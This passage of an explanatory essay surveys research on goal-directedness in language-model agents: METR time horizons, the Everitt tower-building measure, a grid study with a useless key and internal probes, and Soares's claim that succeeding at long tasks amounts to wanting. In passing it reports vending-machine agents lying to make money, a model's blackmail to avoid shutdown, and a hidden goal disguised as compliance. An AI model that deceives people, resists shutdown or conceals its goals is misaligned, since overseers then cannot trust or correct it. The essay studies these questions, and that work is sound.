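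The balance is also a poor test of goal drift, in which an agent gradually comes to pursue something other than what it was asked to do. An agent that stopped pursuing profit in July would finish with less money, but so would one that pursued it all year and set its prices badly. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check each agent's decisions against the goal throughout the year and see whether the agent returned to the goal when reminded.

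Real customers are harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Eight of the listed businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had made 11 sales between them, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are better evidence about how hard it is to find customers than about whether the models will keep trying.

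### What these results owe to text

The leading agents in all these tests had agentic training, so their success doesn't show what training on text alone would have produced. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is closer to a text-only model because it predates developers' turn to large-scale reinforcement learning, but its makers had tuned it on human ratings. The best horizon has grown more than 400-fold since then. Over the same period developers also built larger models, chose better data and improved their scaffolds, and METR's results don't show how much each change contributed.

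Agents' time horizons began growing faster at about the time that reinforcement learning became a new focus, which is weak evidence that it contributed. In METR's January analysis, horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. These are close to the tasks on which horizons are longest.

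Running a 2026 base model on METR's tasks would help, but a low score would be hard to interpret. A base model can reason far better when its answer begins with "Okay", so the model might fail only because nobody had found the right way to start its answer.

### Ability and effort

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

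GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging nine measurements cuts the error to a third. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task. They then used those errors in a simulation to predict how tall its towers should be.

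With four blocks, a random pair stacks to 15 centimetres on average and the best pair to 17. If a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 15.9, it gains 0.9 centimetres over random pairs when it could have gained 1.8. Its goal-directedness is therefore 0.9/1.8, or 0.5.

In other tasks, the agent had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, one action in five went wrong at random, and one status update in five included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, with 30 runs per setting.

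Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and, given the margin of error, may have reached the full score on every task. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by having models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. The results of such tests were consistent with the main measure, which suggests the measure captures something stable about each model. Persistence in repetitive tasks can be misleading, though, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action.

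The method makes the questionable assumption that a model which can do each part can also do the whole, but joining steps is an ability too. Men and colleagues' small model could make every item in a single step but almost never completed a longer recipe, and under this measure that failure would be counted as a lack of goal-directedness. The height-measuring result is more persuasive, since a model that can take many measurements on one task can presumably take them on another. All eight models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

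### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating a grid. The model could see the whole grid, including the walls and the goal, and moved one square at a time.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model had not just learned to favour some directions or layouts.

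The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up 17 per cent of the time. Three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. On other grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

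Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it picked up a habit from text about other people's goals that interfered with its own task. The effect was mostly small, since the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs with a key and no door.

Probes trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. They located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, but were poor at finding walls. Fifty-eight per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

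That figure needs a comparison with chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also suited the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probes missed something the model used. When the researchers altered activity at the probed positions in a single layer, the model's behaviour didn't change. They had to intervene on all layers at once to affect it, and they leave open whether the map they found causes the moves.

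Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 42 to 66 per cent for the next move but fell for longer sequences. The model seems to have represented a rough plan at first, and then mainly the next move.

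### Success and wanting

In the essay mentioned earlier, AI safety researcher Nate Soares claims that succeeding at long tasks and wanting, in the behavioural sense, are more or less the same fact, because nobody can plan for every obstacle in advance. If a project reaches 30 points where any of three things might happen, a complete plan needs about 200 trillion branches. Whatever carries out the project therefore has to work out each step as events unfold, while still aiming at the same outcome.

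Critics agree that something has to replan, but they doubt that it needs a long-term goal of its own. A program could ask a model every morning which action would now do most to get the bakery open. The model would only have to answer that morning's question, and it could answer just as well if the question were how to keep the bakery closed. Similarly, a company can spend 15 years developing a drug even if no employee stays for more than five.

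Defenders of the claim reply that the wanting then belongs to the whole system, as some people say of a model in a scaffold. They also expect more of it to belong to the model itself in harder projects. To explain how to build a fusion power plant, for instance, a model would have to foresee obstacles and plan around them, perhaps by much the same process as an agent building one.

If a system counts as wanting whatever it manages to achieve, then successful agents want things by definition. The critics' main objection is that this doesn't show such an agent would resist being switched off or given different work, and worries about dangerous AI usually depend on such resistance.

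Current agents give the critics some support. The same model can do a day's worth of work on a programming task under one prompt and run a vending machine under another, so it evidently doesn't need one lasting goal of its own to do either. This is weaker evidence about future agents, which may have to manage projects too large for anyone to specify in a prompt.

### Goals given in a prompt and goals that persist

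A goal given in a prompt should disappear when the prompt changes, while a persisting goal would show up under many different prompts, including some that ask for something else. A researcher can't tell which kind of goal an agent has by observing one task, because any series of actions fits some goal. The researcher would need to change the instructions, block the usual routes, and see whether the agent still pursues the same result.

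The vending machine agents lied to make money, but making money was their assignment. Andon Labs could test whether they had a lasting interest in money by asking them to run the machine at cost for a charity and seeing whether they still built up cash. The model's behaviour in the blackmail test described earlier seems closer to pursuing a persisting goal, since nobody had asked it to avoid being shut down, but a model continuing a dramatic story might have done the same.

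The model's attraction to useless keys persisted without an instruction. This hardly counts as a goal, because the model usually walked past the key and nobody tested whether it would overcome an obstacle to get one. Training can evidently leave a tendency that the prompt doesn't fully control, even when it is too weak to organise the agent's behaviour.

Persistent goals also need not be permanent. People want food all their lives, but someone who wants to keep a market stall going may give it up without regret when it stops making money. An AI system could have many goals like that and never act to protect them.

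A strong, persistent goal could be the hardest to detect. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a goal its developers didn't intend might behave as they wanted whenever that helped it reach its own goal. This is one reason to examine internal activity as well as behaviour, but the researchers trained their probes to find the position of a goal that the prompt had already supplied. A goal that nobody had mentioned would be harder to find, because they wouldn't know what to train the probe to recognise.
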